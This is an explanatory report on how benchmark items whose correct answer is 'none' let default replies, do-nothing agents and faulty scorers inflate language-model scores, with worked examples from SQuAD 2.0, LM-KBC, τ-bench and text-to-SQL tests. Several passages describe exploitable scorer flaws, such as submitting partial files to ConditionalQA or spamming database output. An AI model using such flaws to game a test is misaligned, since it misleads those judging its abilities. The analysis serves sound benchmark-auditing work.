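# Empty-answer items in language-model tests: how replying "no answer" inflates scores and how rebalancing corrects it

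## What empty-answer items are and why a default reply can score on them

An empty-answer item, or empty item, is a test question whose correct answer is "none": an empty list, "unanswerable" or, in tests of action, doing nothing. Many tests of language models contain them. In a 2022 contest, for example, models had to fill in a knowledge base, a structured store of facts such as Wikidata. When asked where someone died, the correct answer was Rome for the composer Ennio Morricone but an empty list for Barack Obama, who was alive. In *Prompting as Probing*, Alivanistos, Báez Santamaría and colleagues (2022) included both questions in the prompt of their contest entry to show the model, GPT-3, that returning nothing is sometimes right.

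A program that contained no facts about anyone and returned an empty list for every name would get Obama right too. It would do well on the whole question type, because in the contest's public data the place-of-death question had 0.50 correct answers per person on average, so at least half of the people had none (own calculation). This program is the always-empty baseline, and its score on a test, under that test's scoring rule, is the floor. It scores nothing on answerable items such as Morricone's, which have at least one correct non-empty answer. Few real models return an empty answer every time, but a model can have a default reply that it falls back on regardless of the item. If that reply is "none", the model gains points wherever "none" happens to be correct.

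### Why tests contain empty items

Test makers could avoid the difficulty by leaving out empty items, as in the first version of SQuAD, a Stanford reading test in which a system picks the answer to a question out of a Wikipedia paragraph. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) argued in *Know What You Don't Know* that a system could then score by choosing the text that looked most related to the question, without checking that the text supported the answer. For SQuAD 2.0, they had crowdworkers write 53,775 questions that the paragraph seems to answer but doesn't. One paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty on whales without naming it and, a few words later, the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. The question asks for the treaty's name, and a careless reader might answer with the Act. The best of three systems scored 85.8 out of 100 on the old test (in F1, a measure of word overlap) and 66.3 on the new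 one, on which humans scored 89.5.

Recent models often still choose an option when the correct one is missing. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) pooled the options of several multiple-choice questions about one passage, deleted some of the correct options and told the models that a question might have no answer. Seven of eight open-weight models answered 87 to 100% of the questions whose correct option had been deleted, while Gemini 3.8 Flash answered only 17%. The models ran with little or no step-by-step reasoning, so these figures don't show their best performance.

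Outside a test, a model that over-answers in this way invents facts. In the contest entry, GPT-3 named Trinidad and Tobago as a neighbour of Barbados, which is an island. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 20 datasets on declining to answer, includes a more worrying example in which an owner asks how much prednisone to give a dog on 5 mg per kilogram. The owner leaves out the dog's weight, so any definite dose is a guess. Such errors would not show up in a test made only of answerable items.

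### The score as a weighted average

Let π be the empty share, the fraction of a test's items that are empty. Let E be a model's accuracy on the empty items and A its accuracy on the answerable ones. Out of N items, πN are empty and the model gets E·πN of them right; the other (1−π)N are answerable and it gets A·(1−π)N right. Adding the two and dividing by N gives

**score = π·E + (1−π)·A**

The formula holds for any score that averages over items, including scores with partial credit, as long as E and A are averages of the same credit. Scoring rules that pool answers across items need separate treatment.

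On a test of 100 items, 60 of them empty, the always-empty baseline has E = 1 and A = 0, and scores 60%. A model that gets 36 of the 40 answerable items right but invents an answer to 42 of the 60 empty ones gets 18 + 36 = 54 items right. Its score of 54% is lower than that of the baseline, which requires no knowledge. In general, a model beats the baseline only if it gets more answerable items right than empty items wrong, and here 36 is less than 42.

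The table adds a third made-up system, which often answers "none" by default, and gives results for all three on a second test with only 20 empty items.

| System | E | A | Score, 60 of 100 empty | Score, 20 of 100 empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-empty baseline | 1.0 | 0.0 | 60% | 20% |
| Answers well, over-answers | 0.3 | 0.9 | 54% | 78% |
| Often falls back on "none" | 0.9 | 0.3 | 66% | 42% |

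The two models swap ranks even though neither has changed. When π changes, a model's score shifts in proportion to the gap E − A, so a model with equal accuracy on both kinds of item gets the same score at any share. The gap often reflects a model's answer prior, which is how likely it is to give each reply before the item's content is taken into account. Answer-prior inflation is the part of a score that comes from a default reply matching a common label, measured against the score at a stated reference share. The third system's 66% includes 24 points of inflation if the reference share is 20%, but 6 points if it is 50%, so an inflation figure means little without its reference share.

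*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight current models on 194 multiple-choice questions drawn from Arctic research, each in two versions. One version included the correct option, and the other replaced it with a wrong one. Both let the model abstain. Half the items were therefore empty, so a model that always abstained would score 0.5. Seven models scored below that, between 0.266 and 0.458, and only ChatGPT Astra scored above it, at 0.541.

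Solving the formula for A helps explain Astra's score. Astra abstained on 74.1% of the empty items, and its accuracy on the answerable ones was about 0.34. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol almost never abstained (2.1% of empty items) and had an accuracy of about 0.58 on the answerable ones, but its overall score was 0.298. If less than roughly a quarter of the items had been empty, Sol would have scored higher than Astra. The accuracies on answerable items and the one-quarter threshold are this report's calculations from the published rates. They are approximate because the overall scores are medians of three runs, while the abstention rates pool those runs.

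Remedies can change either the mix of items or the way the score is computed. Downsampling changes π by removing items of the over-represented kind until the test reaches a target share. Capping limits the share or number of empty items, overall or within each group of items. Balanced accuracy leaves the test unchanged and averages E and A equally, so the mix of items no longer affects the score, though the always-empty baseline still gets 50%.

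### How much the empty share varies

*Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on models that decline to answer, lists the proportion of questions in each dataset that a model should decline. The table gives the survey's figures for seven of these datasets. They are older, but later collections such as AbstentionBench reuse several of them.

| Question set | Items counted | Empty share | Where the empty items come from |
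|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 (2018) | 8,862 | 50% | Crowdworkers wrote questions that the paragraph does not answer |
| Natural Questions (2019) | 7,842 | 50% | Google searches paired with text that lacks the answer |
| MuSiQue (2022) | 4,918 | 50% | Makers removed paragraphs needed for one step of the answer |
| SelfAware (2023) | 3,369 | 31% | Questions from sites such as Quora that annotators judged unanswerable |
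| QuAC (2018) | 7,353 | 20% | The person asking could not see the text |
| QASPER (2021) | 1,451 | 10% | Experts' questions that the scientific paper does not answer |
| CoQA (2018) | 127,000 (all splits) | 1.3% | The person asking could see the text, so few questions missed |

Under plain accuracy, the third column is also the score a model would get by always replying "no answer". A score of 55% would be barely above that baseline on MuSiQue but far above it on CoQA.

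Most of this variation comes from how people collected the questions. QuAC and CoQA are both sets of conversations about a passage. In QuAC, by Choi, He and colleagues (2018), the "student" saw only a heading and the article's first paragraph while a "teacher" had the full text, and one question in five had no answer in that text. Conversations ended once they had more than two unanswerable questions, which kept that share down. In CoQA, by Reddy, Chen and Manning (2018), both people saw the passage. *Learn to Resolve Conversational Dependency* (2021) attributes CoQA's low share of unanswerable questions to this.

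Almost half of the SQuAD 2.0 test set is empty items because Rajpurkar and colleagues dropped every article for which they had no unanswerable questions. This left 4,332 empty items out of 8,862, so a system that always abstained scored 48.9, the same as the empty percentage. The training set is only about one-third empty, and Reddy and colleagues put SQuAD at 33.3% in their own comparison. Anyone who quotes a dataset's empty share should therefore name the split.

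None of these figures measures the share of empty cases that a system meets in real use. QuAC's questions may be the most like those in real use, since people do ask about texts they have not read. *A Qualitative Comparison of CoQA, SQuAD 2.0 and QuAC* (2018) notes that some SQuAD 2.0 questions are unlikely to come from anyone who doesn't already know a good deal about the passage.

Whether an item is empty can also depend on what counts as a source. A question about Mauritius's land neighbours is empty whatever the source, because Mauritius has none. An empty Natural Questions item lacks an answer only in the text that accompanies it. Kirichenko and colleagues left a version of that set out of their collection because many of its "unanswerable" questions could be answered without the text. In the Arctic test, the question always has an answer, and only the list of options changes.

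A very small empty share is also a problem, because a model that never answers "none" loses almost no points. In *Multi-Type Conversational Question-Answer Generation with Closed-ended and Unanswerable Questions* (2022), a system trained on CoQA's own data scored 65.0 on open questions, 79.8 on closed ones and 0.0 on unanswerable ones. Because only 1.3% of CoQA's questions are unanswerable, that zero lowers the overall score by about one point. *SanSi* (2026), a paper on a small decision model, uses a test set with 382 empty items out of 10,027. Moving the threshold at which an unsure output counts as "no answer" changed overall accuracy by at most 0.7 points. By the formula, with π at 3.8%, raising E from 0 to 1 adds only 3.8 points.

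### Three sources of the same "none"

A model can earn the same E in different ways. When asked where a living politician died, it may have the information that he is alive and conclude that no place of death exists. It may have no idea who he is and decline to answer. Or it may return an empty list to most questions of this form, whoever the person is. The reply and the credit are the same in all three cases, but the item is meant to measure the ability to find that no answer exists. Declining out of ignorance still has some value to a user, who would presumably prefer a blank to an invented city. Returning an empty list by habit has none, because the model would have done the same for Morricone, who does have a place of death.

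The labels can blur the difference further. In the 2026 edition of the knowledge contest run by AKBC (2026), a workshop on knowledge-base construction, the correct answer for a person's city of death is empty both when the person is alive and when the city is unknown. A model that has never encountered the person gets the point in both cases by replying "no answer".

GPT-3 made the opposite mistake in 2022 when it gave an empty answer for where the writer Rachel Caine died, which was Texas. An empty answer doesn't show whether the model lacked the fact or was giving a default reply. Alivanistos and colleagues also observed that letting the model answer "None", which was meant for cases where no such fact exists, made it more likely to leave out uncertain answers.

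Wen and colleagues distinguish questions that nobody could answer, questions that the model cannot answer, and requests that a model should refuse on ethical grounds. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, likewise separates declining because of low confidence from refusing because of policy, and would score refusals separately from capability. Neither classification has a category for abstaining out of habit, perhaps because habit is not a reason to abstain, but habit matters a great deal when interpreting a test score.

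Answerable items help show why a model scores well on empty ones. A model that detects missing answers should reply "none" much more often when the answer is missing than when it is there. In the Arctic test, ChatGPT Astra abstained on 74.1% of the empty items but also on 63.0% of their answerable twins, a difference of 11.1 points. So very little of Astra's high E comes from detecting that the right option is missing. Across the eight models, the average difference was 5.05 points, and the difference remained statistically significant for only two models after correction for multiple testing.

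The remaining explanations are doubt and habit, and the published rates allow a guess at which applies to each model. Astra was right on about 92% of the answerable items it attempted (own calculation). Claude Sonnet 5 abstained on 48.5% of the answerable items and was right on only about 59% of the rest, which is close to the accuracy of Sol, a model that attempted nearly everything. Astra's abstentions therefore look like fairly well-placed doubt, while Sonnet 5's look closer to habit. The comparison is loose because the models differ in knowledge and nobody made them answer the questions they skipped.

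The format of the question also affects how often models decline to answer. Eltahir and colleagues put the same questions, with the same answers removed, into ordinary multiple-choice form with "none of these" as one of the options. Every model then answered fewer of the empty items, and ten of the eleven declined more of the answerable ones. With the same knowledge of the passages, Qwen3-32B went from answering 99% of the empty items to 52%, and from declining none of the answerable items to declining 11%.

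## Working out what silence earns under a scoring rule

When a scorer marks each item right or wrong, the floor equals the empty share. Many tests instead ask for a list, such as every country that borders a given one, and give partial credit for a partly correct list. The floor then also depends on how the scorer handles empty lists. On the ten-item test below, the same file of blank answers can score anywhere from 0 to 1, depending on that handling.

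### Why empty lists need a rule of their own

Let S be the set of answers that a model gives to an item, G the set of correct answers (the reference set) and T the number of answers that appear in both. The usual measures are

**precision = T / |S|, recall = T / |G|, F1 = 2T / (|S| + |G|)**

where |S| and |G| are the sizes of the two sets and F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. If the model returns an empty list, precision is 0/0. If the item is empty, recall is 0/0. F1 causes no trouble as long as one of the sets has a member, because T is then 0 and so is F1. When both sets are empty, F1 is 0/0 too, and this is exactly the case in which the model has correctly answered "none". Arithmetic gives no value here, so whoever writes the scorer has to choose one.

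Suppose a test asks for the land neighbours of ten countries. Six are islands with none (Barbados, Iceland, Jamaica, Madagascar, Malta and Mauritius). The other four have eight neighbours in total (Portugal one, Lesotho one, Mongolia two, Thailand four). The always-empty baseline returns ten empty lists. A second made-up system lists all eight real neighbours correctly but also invents one neighbour for each island. The table shows both systems' scores under seven rules.

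| Scoring rule | Always-empty baseline | System that always answers | Floor at empty share π |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 averaged over items; two empty sets score 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | π |
| F1 averaged over items; two empty sets score 0 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Precision averaged over items; an empty prediction gets 1 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 1 |
| F1 computed from average precision and average recall | 0.75 | 0.57 | 2π/(1+π) |
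| F1 averaged after dropping the empty items | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| F1 from counts pooled over all items | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0 |
| F1 for the decision to answer "none" | 0.75 | 0.00 | 2π/(1+π) |

The baseline wins under four of the seven rules and loses under the other three. A perfect system would get 1.00 under every rule except the one that scores two empty sets as 0. Under that rule it would get 0.40, the same as the system that invents neighbours.

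### Rules that average over items

In *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, Khalil and Mourad (2026) describe their entry in the 2026 edition of the knowledge-base contest and how the contest scores entries. A row scores 1 if the prediction and the reference are both empty, 0 if only one of them is, and the ordinary F1 otherwise. The contest score is the average over rows. Nearly 20% of the rows have an empty reference, so a program that returned only blanks would score about 0.20.

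The organisers' baseline never abstains, so it gets 0 on every empty row. It scored 0.2964 overall, so it averaged about 0.37 on the answerable rows and beat silence by only about 0.10 (own calculation). The score for silence also varies by question type. It is around 0.40 on city-of-death questions, because about 40% of the people in those rows are alive, and 0 on questions about a lake's area, because every lake has one.

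Under this rule, if a question has at most one answer, a blank scores on average the probability that the item is empty, and a guess scores the probability that the guess is right. To maximize its expected score, a system should therefore answer only when its guess is more likely to be right than the item is to be empty. Khalil and Mourad arrived at a similar policy by tuning. Their system asks the model for a person's city of death 128 times and returns a city only if at least 40% of the samples name it, a threshold they chose because it gave the best official score on the training data. That threshold is close to the share of living people, though the match may be partly luck, since an answer's frequency among samples isn't the same as its probability of being right.

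GraphWalks, a test from OpenAI, uses the same convention. In its "Parents" problems, a model reads a long list of links in a network and returns all the nodes that link to a given one. Zou and Tang (2026), in *Trace as State*, ran 100 Parents problems, 13 of which have no correct nodes, so a model that always returns an empty set scores 13% on both F1 and exact match. DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview matched the reference set exactly in 29.2% of its first attempts, which looks rather weaker against that floor than against zero.

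Setting 0/0 to 0 removes the reward for silence but also the reward for getting an empty item right. An extreme case turned up in a tax test, where the troublesome answer was the number zero rather than an empty list. Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, audited nine public tests in which models apply written rules to cases. For one tax task in LegalBench, a collection of legal tests, the scorer accepts an amount p for a reference amount r only if

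**|p / (r + 0.1) − 1| < 0.1**

The added 0.1 prevents division by zero. But when r is 0, p has to lie between 0.09 and 0.11, and the scorer reads only whole numbers, so no answer to these items can be marked correct. Xiao and Cai ran the reference answers through the scorer and got 92 out of 96, because four references were zero. Test makers could run the same check on empty items, since a scorer that gives its own reference answers less than full marks has a fault.

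A blank contains no wrong answers, which is the argument for giving it a precision of 1. The contest organisers' published results for their 2024 baselines show the effect (LM-KBC, 2024). BERT, an old and small language model, returned an empty list for all 100 questions about the number of episodes in a series. It got a precision of 1.000, but its recall and F1 were both 0.000. Llama 3 8B left nine of ten questions about award winners blank and got the tenth wrong, for a precision of 0.900. Across all question types, BERT's precision was 0.463, which on its own suggests a fairly careful model, but about 0.32 of that came from its 120 blanks (own calculation).

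The order of averaging also affects the score. For the ten countries, suppose recall is 1 whenever an item is empty, to mirror the rule for precision. The baseline then has an average precision of 1 and an average recall of 0.6. Its F1 is 0.60 if the scorer computes F1 for each item and then averages, but 0.75 if it averages precision and recall before combining them. The 2024 contest averaged F1 item by item. BERT's overall F1 was 0.125, whereas combining its average precision and recall would give about 0.20 (own calculation).

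A floor worked out from the documentation can still be wrong. According to LM-KBC, some people in the 2024 data have no city of death, so blanks should earn some F1 on that question, but they seem to have earned none. Llama 3 8B left 42 of 100 people blank, and its pooled precision of 0.276 and pooled recall of 0.160 fit 16 correct answers out of 58 given and 100 expected (own calculation). The scorer therefore appears to have required an answer for every person, including those who are alive. Perhaps the data stored "no city" as an entry, which an empty list did not match. Running the scorer on a file of blanks in the official format is safer than relying on the description.

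### Rules that drop empty items or pool the counts

Some test makers avoid 0/0 by leaving empty items out of the average. In *From Pixels to Pairs*, Anvari (2026) tested how well small models extract labelled fields, such as a date or a total, from scanned documents. Three of the 50 test forms in one dataset had no fields to extract, which left the measures undefined, so Anvari scored only the other 47.

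Under this rule, a model gets no credit for correctly returning nothing, and it could fill the three dropped forms with made-up fields and keep its score. Anvari also doesn't count extra fields on the remaining forms as errors. This is reasonable, because the annotations cover only part of each receipt and a penalty would fall on some correct extractions. Anvari therefore warns against reading the scores as a measure of how often models make things up. Dropping 3 forms out of 50 can change a score by at most six points, but in the ten-country example, where six items are empty, a system could invent a neighbour for every island and still get a perfect score.

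With pooling, the scorer instead adds up T, |S| and |G| over the whole test and computes precision, recall and F1 once, from the totals. Researchers call the result a micro score, and the average over items a macro score. For the ten countries, the always-empty baseline has T = 0, |S| = 0 and |G| = 8, so its F1 is 0/8 = 0. The system that always answers has T = 8, |S| = 14 and |G| = 8, so its F1 is 16/22, or 0.73.

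An empty item affects these totals only if the model answers it. Each invented neighbour adds one to |S| and lowers precision, while a correct blank adds nothing to any of the three. If the test had a thousand more islands, the baseline would still score 0, and a model that correctly left them all blank would gain nothing. Pooled F1 is therefore hard to inflate with blank answers, but it measures the ability to recognise that there is no answer only by penalising invented answers.

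In the 2024 contest, pooling lowered Llama 3 8B's precision on award winners from 0.900 to 0.000. Pooling still needs a convention for models that leave everything blank, because their pooled precision is 0/0. BERT, for example, got a pooled precision of 1.000 for 100 blanks.

Another drawback of pooling is that items with long answer lists dominate the total. The ten awards in the 2024 contest made up fewer than 3% of the questions but had about three-quarters of all the correct answers in the set (own calculation). Llama 3 8B, which found almost none of the winners, had a recall of 0.257 averaged over items and 0.094 pooled.

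A scorer can also ignore the content of the answers and check only whether the model was right to answer or leave the item blank. Khalil and Mourad report such a score next to the official one. They treat "none" as the class to detect, so precision is the fraction of the model's blanks that are correct and recall is the fraction of empty items that it left blank. Their system got an F1 of 0.798. The always-empty baseline has a recall of 1 and a precision of π, the share of items that are empty, so its F1 is 2π/(1+π). With 20% of the items empty, that is 0.33. If 60% had been empty, the baseline would have scored 0.75, and 0.798 would have been only a small improvement over it.

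### When annotators disagree about whether there is an answer

So far we have treated the empty share as fixed, but it depends on the people who decide which items are empty, and they miss some answers. Riley, Shakeri and colleagues (2025), in *TyDI QA-WANA*, collected about 28,000 questions in ten language varieties of West Asia and North Africa and paired each with a whole Wikipedia article. For the development and test questions, three annotators each marked the shortest passage that answers the question, or NULL if they found none.

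Annotators often pick slightly different passages. Asked when a historical figure died, two marked "1318" and one marked "13 July 1318". The scorer therefore compares a model's answer with all three annotations and keeps the best match. If it treated NULL the same way, a model that replied NULL would get full credit whenever one annotator had overlooked the answer.

The effect could be large. Suppose each of the three annotators independently misses 20% of the answers that are there. The chance that at least one of them misses a given answer is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. A model that always replied NULL would then be marked right on about half of the answerable questions (own calculation, with a made-up error rate).

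Riley and colleagues prevent this with a majority vote. If at least two annotators chose NULL, the scorer discards any other answer; otherwise, it discards any NULL. With the same 20% error rate, the majority would wrongly choose NULL for 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³, or about 10%, of the answerable questions. The rule also removes an answer that one annotator mistakenly marked when the other two chose NULL. Asked when Ukraine adopted its first constitution, one annotator marked 28 June, which the article mentions as Constitution Day. The other two found no answer, so the scorer drops the date.

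The majority rule keeps the score for always answering NULL from rising further, but that score is already high. Under this scorer, it equals the share of questions with a NULL majority, which runs from 47.9% in Farsi to 82.7% in Tajik. Riley and colleagues think the share is high mainly because some of these Wikipedias are small. In a small Wikipedia, a search is more likely to turn up an irrelevant article, and the articles are shorter.

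In the reported results, Gemini 1.5 Pro, by now an old model, had an F1 below the NULL share in five of the ten varieties (own calculation). In Armenian it scored 74.8, while always replying "no answer" would have scored about 76.7. In Algerian Arabic it scored 48.2, against a floor of about 69.6 for always replying "no answer". In Egyptian Arabic it scored 57.9, which was above the floor of about 49.2. A reader who saw only the F1 scores would conclude that the model was much better at Armenian than at Egyptian Arabic. The comparison with the floor is approximate because the NULL shares cover all the data, including training questions with a single annotator, while the scores cover only the development questions. It is least reliable for Farsi and Tajik, which have only 105 and 86 development questions.

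### Blank, missing and malformed replies

A model can also fail to produce a usable answer, and scorers differ on whether that counts as "none". ConditionalQA asks questions about policy documents, and the correct reply to an unanswerable question is an empty answer list. Xiao and Cai found that its official scorer leaves a question out of the average if the submitted file has no entry for it. The code sets the score of a missing prediction to zero but adds up scores only for predictions that are present, so the zeros never count.

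They confirmed this on the 285 development questions. A file that copied every reference answer scored 1. Deleting one entry left the score at 1, while replacing that entry with a wrong answer lowered it to 284/285. A model could therefore get a perfect score by submitting only a few answers it was sure of, as long as they covered every category the scorer reports. If a category is empty, the program divides by zero and stops.

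The fault changed the results of real models. Xiao and Cai asked three models for answers in JSON, a structured text format, and some replies were unusable. They then repaired the scorer so that it counts all 285 questions and scores a missing entry as zero.

| Model | Missing entries | Official score (%) | Repaired score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 0 | 58.63 | 58.63 |
| GPT6 Luna | 24 | 52.34 | 47.93 |
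| Gemma 4 31B | 53 | 58.02 | 47.23 |

Before the repair, Gemma looked almost as good as Haiku and clearly better than Luna. After the repair, it is 11 points behind Haiku and slightly behind Luna. The repaired scores partly measure whether a model can produce valid JSON, which is a different skill from reading policy documents, so it helps to publish the number of missing entries with them. Complete files score the same before and after the repair, and the eight published files from earlier work that Xiao and Cai checked were complete.

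After the repair, a missing entry gets zero even if the question is unanswerable, while an explicit empty list can get full credit for the same question. GraphWalks scoring makes the same distinction. The model has to end with a line containing an empty list in brackets, and a reply that stops early or lacks that line gets zero, whatever the correct answer is.

Other scorers are more forgiving. Anvari counts a reply that the program can't read as an empty prediction. This is harmless in that study because the average excludes empty forms. On a test where two empty sets score 1, it would give a model points for an unreadable reply to an empty item. Riley and colleagues noticed that Gemini sometimes wrote a sentence such as "I can't find an answer to this question" instead of the required "no answer". They had the model check its own output a second time and counted such sentences as "no answer",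 since they weren't trying to measure how well it followed the format. That seems fair because such a sentence, unlike a garbled reply, does mean that there is no answer.

### Database queries that return no rows

Empty results can also inflate scores in tests where the model never replies "none". In text-to-SQL, a model turns a question into a query in SQL, the standard database language. The most common measure is execution accuracy, which *A Survey on Text-to-SQL Parsing* (2022) defines by running the model's query and the reference query on the test database and comparing the results. If the reference query returns no rows, any wrong query that also returns no rows counts as correct. *Taming SQL Complexity* (2025) warns about this for test databases with little data, where many different wrong queries can return no rows.

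*LLMSQL* (2025) re-examined WikiSQL, a widely used set of questions about Wikipedia tables, and found that 49.25% of its reference queries returned nothing, even though many questions in the set have answers. One cause was mismatched capitalisation. A query searched for a name in lower case while the table had it with capitals, so the database found no match and the item was empty by accident.

A query with an impossible condition, such as asking for rows where 1 equals 2, would match a good part of that 49%. It wouldn't match all of it, because the figure includes queries for a sum or an average, which return a single missing value when no rows fit. To match those, a wrong query would also have to return a single missing value.

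*LLMSQL* repaired the data by changing the capitalisation in the query to match the question and, if the result was still empty, trying other capitalisations until rows appeared. *A Survey on Text-to-SQL Parsing* describes a more general remedy: running the predicted and reference queries on several databases with the same structure but different contents. If a wrong query matches the reference on one database because both return nothing, it is likely to fail on another where the reference returns rows.

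How strongly an empty result indicates an error depends on the test. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, had GPT-5.1 answer questions from two common benchmarks, BIRD and Spider, and a second model judge the answers. In two runs on BIRD, answers whose final query returned no rows were judged right only 6.5% and 3.2% of the time. Before running Spider, they predicted that such answers would be at least 30 points less accurate than the rest of the set. The gap was only 19.6 points. The second model judged 27 of the 37 empty-result answers right (73.0%), compared with 92.6% of answers overall.

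Venkat and Anjali have not established why. They suggest that some Spider questions have empty correct answers because Spider's databases are small, or that the judging model accepts an empty result whenever the reference is also empty. If the second explanation is right, some of those 27 queries may be wrong but happened to match.

Some systems use the opposite shortcut and assume that an empty result is wrong. *Memo-SQL* (2026) reports that AlphaSQL, which generates several queries and votes on their results, discards every query that returns no rows and picks the most common non-empty result. The BIRD figures suggest that this would help on that test, where almost every empty result was an error, but on Spider it would discard right answers more often than wrong ones. *Memo-SQL* excludes only queries that fail to run, and gives the example of a new shop that asks which customers spent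 more than 1,000 on electronics in 2024. If no customer has, the correct query returns no rows, and a system that discards it will return customers who don't fit the description.

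## Running a do-nothing agent on tests of action

Tests of action can also reward a model for doing nothing. In these tests, a model works as an agent, taking a series of steps with tools, such as looking up or cancelling a booking, and a scorer checks the result. If the right result is to leave everything unchanged, an agent that takes no steps gets the point. Such a task is an empty item, and a do-nothing agent is the equivalent of the always-empty baseline.

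A well-documented case is τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents in airline and retail settings that the company Sierra developed in 2024. The agent chats with a customer, played by a second language model, and must follow a written company policy while it reads and edits a database. The scorer compares the final database with a target state. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) counts this as a strength because it leaves no room for subjective judgement.

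*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a τ-bench task in which a customer wants to cancel a flight and get a refund. A good agent looks up the booking, sees that the ticket is non-refundable and turns the request down. Refusing leaves the database unchanged, so the target is its starting state. τ-bench can also require the agent's messages to contain certain text, but it doesn't for this task.

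Suppose the agent ends the conversation immediately. The database is still in its starting state and the scorer has no text to look for, so the agent passes without opening the booking or reading the policy. An agent that refused for the wrong reason would also pass.

### How much doing nothing earns

Zhu and colleagues ran an agent that returns immediately, and it passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6.0% of the retail tasks. A "spamming" agent that outputs all the data in the database passed 40% and 9.6%. Outputting the data doesn't change the database, so the spamming agent passes every task that the do-nothing agent passes. Its additional passes come from tasks that require a short piece of text, such as "4", which is bound to appear somewhere in the output. The airline percentages correspond to 19 and 20 of the 50 tasks (own calculation).

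In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded conversations through τ-bench's official scorer. A successful conversation scored 1. When they corrupted one change to the database, or made a required answer wrong, the score fell to 0. The scorer therefore works as intended when a task requires a change or an answer. But an empty record satisfied 5 of the 115 retail tasks, because those tasks require neither.

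Five tasks are 4.3% of the retail part, while the 6.0% from 2025 corresponds to about seven. The test's files may have changed in between, or the two teams may have handled some tasks differently. Either way, the retail floor is small compared with the effect of changing a model's scaffold, the prompts and control logic around it. Zhang and colleagues moved one model's retail score by as much as 27 points that way. The airline floor, however, is large enough to change how one reads a score.

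τ-bench was one of ten tests that Zhu and colleagues assessed with their Agentic Benchmark Checklist. The checklist asks whether solving a task really requires the skill in question (task validity), whether the scorer recognises success correctly (outcome validity), and whether the published report lets readers interpret the scores. One reporting item asks for the result of a trivial agent, such as one that does nothing. Nine of the ten tests didn't report one. The exception was GAIA, a test of general assistants, which got credit for including results from a search engine.

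The same fault appears outside customer service in WebArena, where agents carry out tasks on websites. Some tasks have "N/A" as the correct answer, and the language model that judges the answers accepts an empty reply. Zhu and colleagues found that a do-nothing agent could pass 4.4% of the tasks.

### Comparing real agents with one that does nothing

An agent built on GPT-4o, now an old model, solved 35% of the airline tasks, three percentage points less than the do-nothing agent. GPT-4o may still have been useful for the job, because its successes could include many tasks that require changing the database, all of which the do-nothing agent fails.

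*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks, including the original version of τ-bench's airline tasks, so the 38% floor should apply to its airline scores too. An agent that scores 54% on these tasks passes 27 of the 50. It could have solved as few as 8 of the 31 tasks that need a change, if it passed all 19 that need none, or as many as 27, if it failed all 19. Its success rate on the tasks that need a change could therefore be anywhere from 26% to 87%. An agent that scores 30%, or 15 out of 50, is below the floor, but it could have solved anywhere from none to 15 of those 31 tasks (own calculations).

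The comparison shows that a score near or below 38% is not, on its own, evidence that an agent can do the work. Judging that requires separate results for the tasks that need no change and for the rest. Small differences in score also mean little, because one airline task is worth two points and Kapoor and colleagues could afford only a single run for most of their evaluations.

The floor matters more when a test measures reliability. τ-bench results often use pass^k, the share of tasks that an agent solves in all of k independent attempts. A do-nothing agent does the same thing every time, so it scores 38% for any k. An agent that solves every task 80% of the time scores 80% for k = 1, but for k = 5 it scores 0.8⁵, or 33%, which is lower than the do-nothing agent's score.

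In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) evaluated 13 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.5, on the 50 airline tasks. The models' average pass^5 was 20.8%, about 17 points below the do-nothing agent's 38%.

Part of that gap is due to faulty tasks. Kirgis and colleagues read the conversation logs and judged 25 of the 50 tasks to be flawed. Nine had reference actions that conflict with the written policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Five of the nine policy conflicts involved a cancellation that the policy doesn't allow. If the reference actions include that cancellation, as seems likely, an agent that correctly refuses it fails the task, even though the airline test appears to reward some agents for doing nothing.

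When Kirgis and colleagues left out the flawed tasks, the average pass^5 rose to 40.0%. The do-nothing agent's score on the full set is two points lower, but it has to be measured again on the remaining 25 tasks before the two can be compared. The 19 tasks that the do-nothing agent passes could all be among those 25, or all among the ones removed, so its new score could be anywhere from 0 to 76% (own calculation). It is probably not close to 0, because in 13 of the remaining tasks the customer pushes the agent to break the policy, and in many of these the right outcome may be a plain refusal.

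Kirgis and colleagues used those 13 tasks to measure how often a customer talks an agent into an improper refund, credit or upgrade. GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although their pass^5 scores were similar. But a do-nothing agent would also get a perfect result on this measure, because it never grants anything. Resistance to persuasion is therefore informative only alongside a score for requests that the agent should carry out.

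### Removing the tasks or asking for evidence

Zhu and colleagues aren't quite consistent about whether the tasks or the scorer is at fault. In their introduction, they use the do-nothing agent as an example of poor task validity. But their website for the checklist, *Establishing Best Practices for Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, gives τ-bench 100 out of 100 for task validity and 50 for outcome validity. If the tasks are at fault, the test maker should remove them. The tasks can stay if the scorer is at fault, but the agent should have to show that it had grounds for refusing.

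The table compares these repairs for four made-up agents on a test like the airline one, with 19 requests the agent should refuse and 31 it should carry out.

| Agent | Original rule | The 19 tasks removed | Must look up the booking | Must also give the correct reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 38% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Refuses everyone with a stock sentence | 38% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Looks up each booking, then refuses, citing the rule that fits best | 38% | 0% | 38% | 38% |
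| Carries out every request, allowed or not | 62% | 100% | 62% | 62% |

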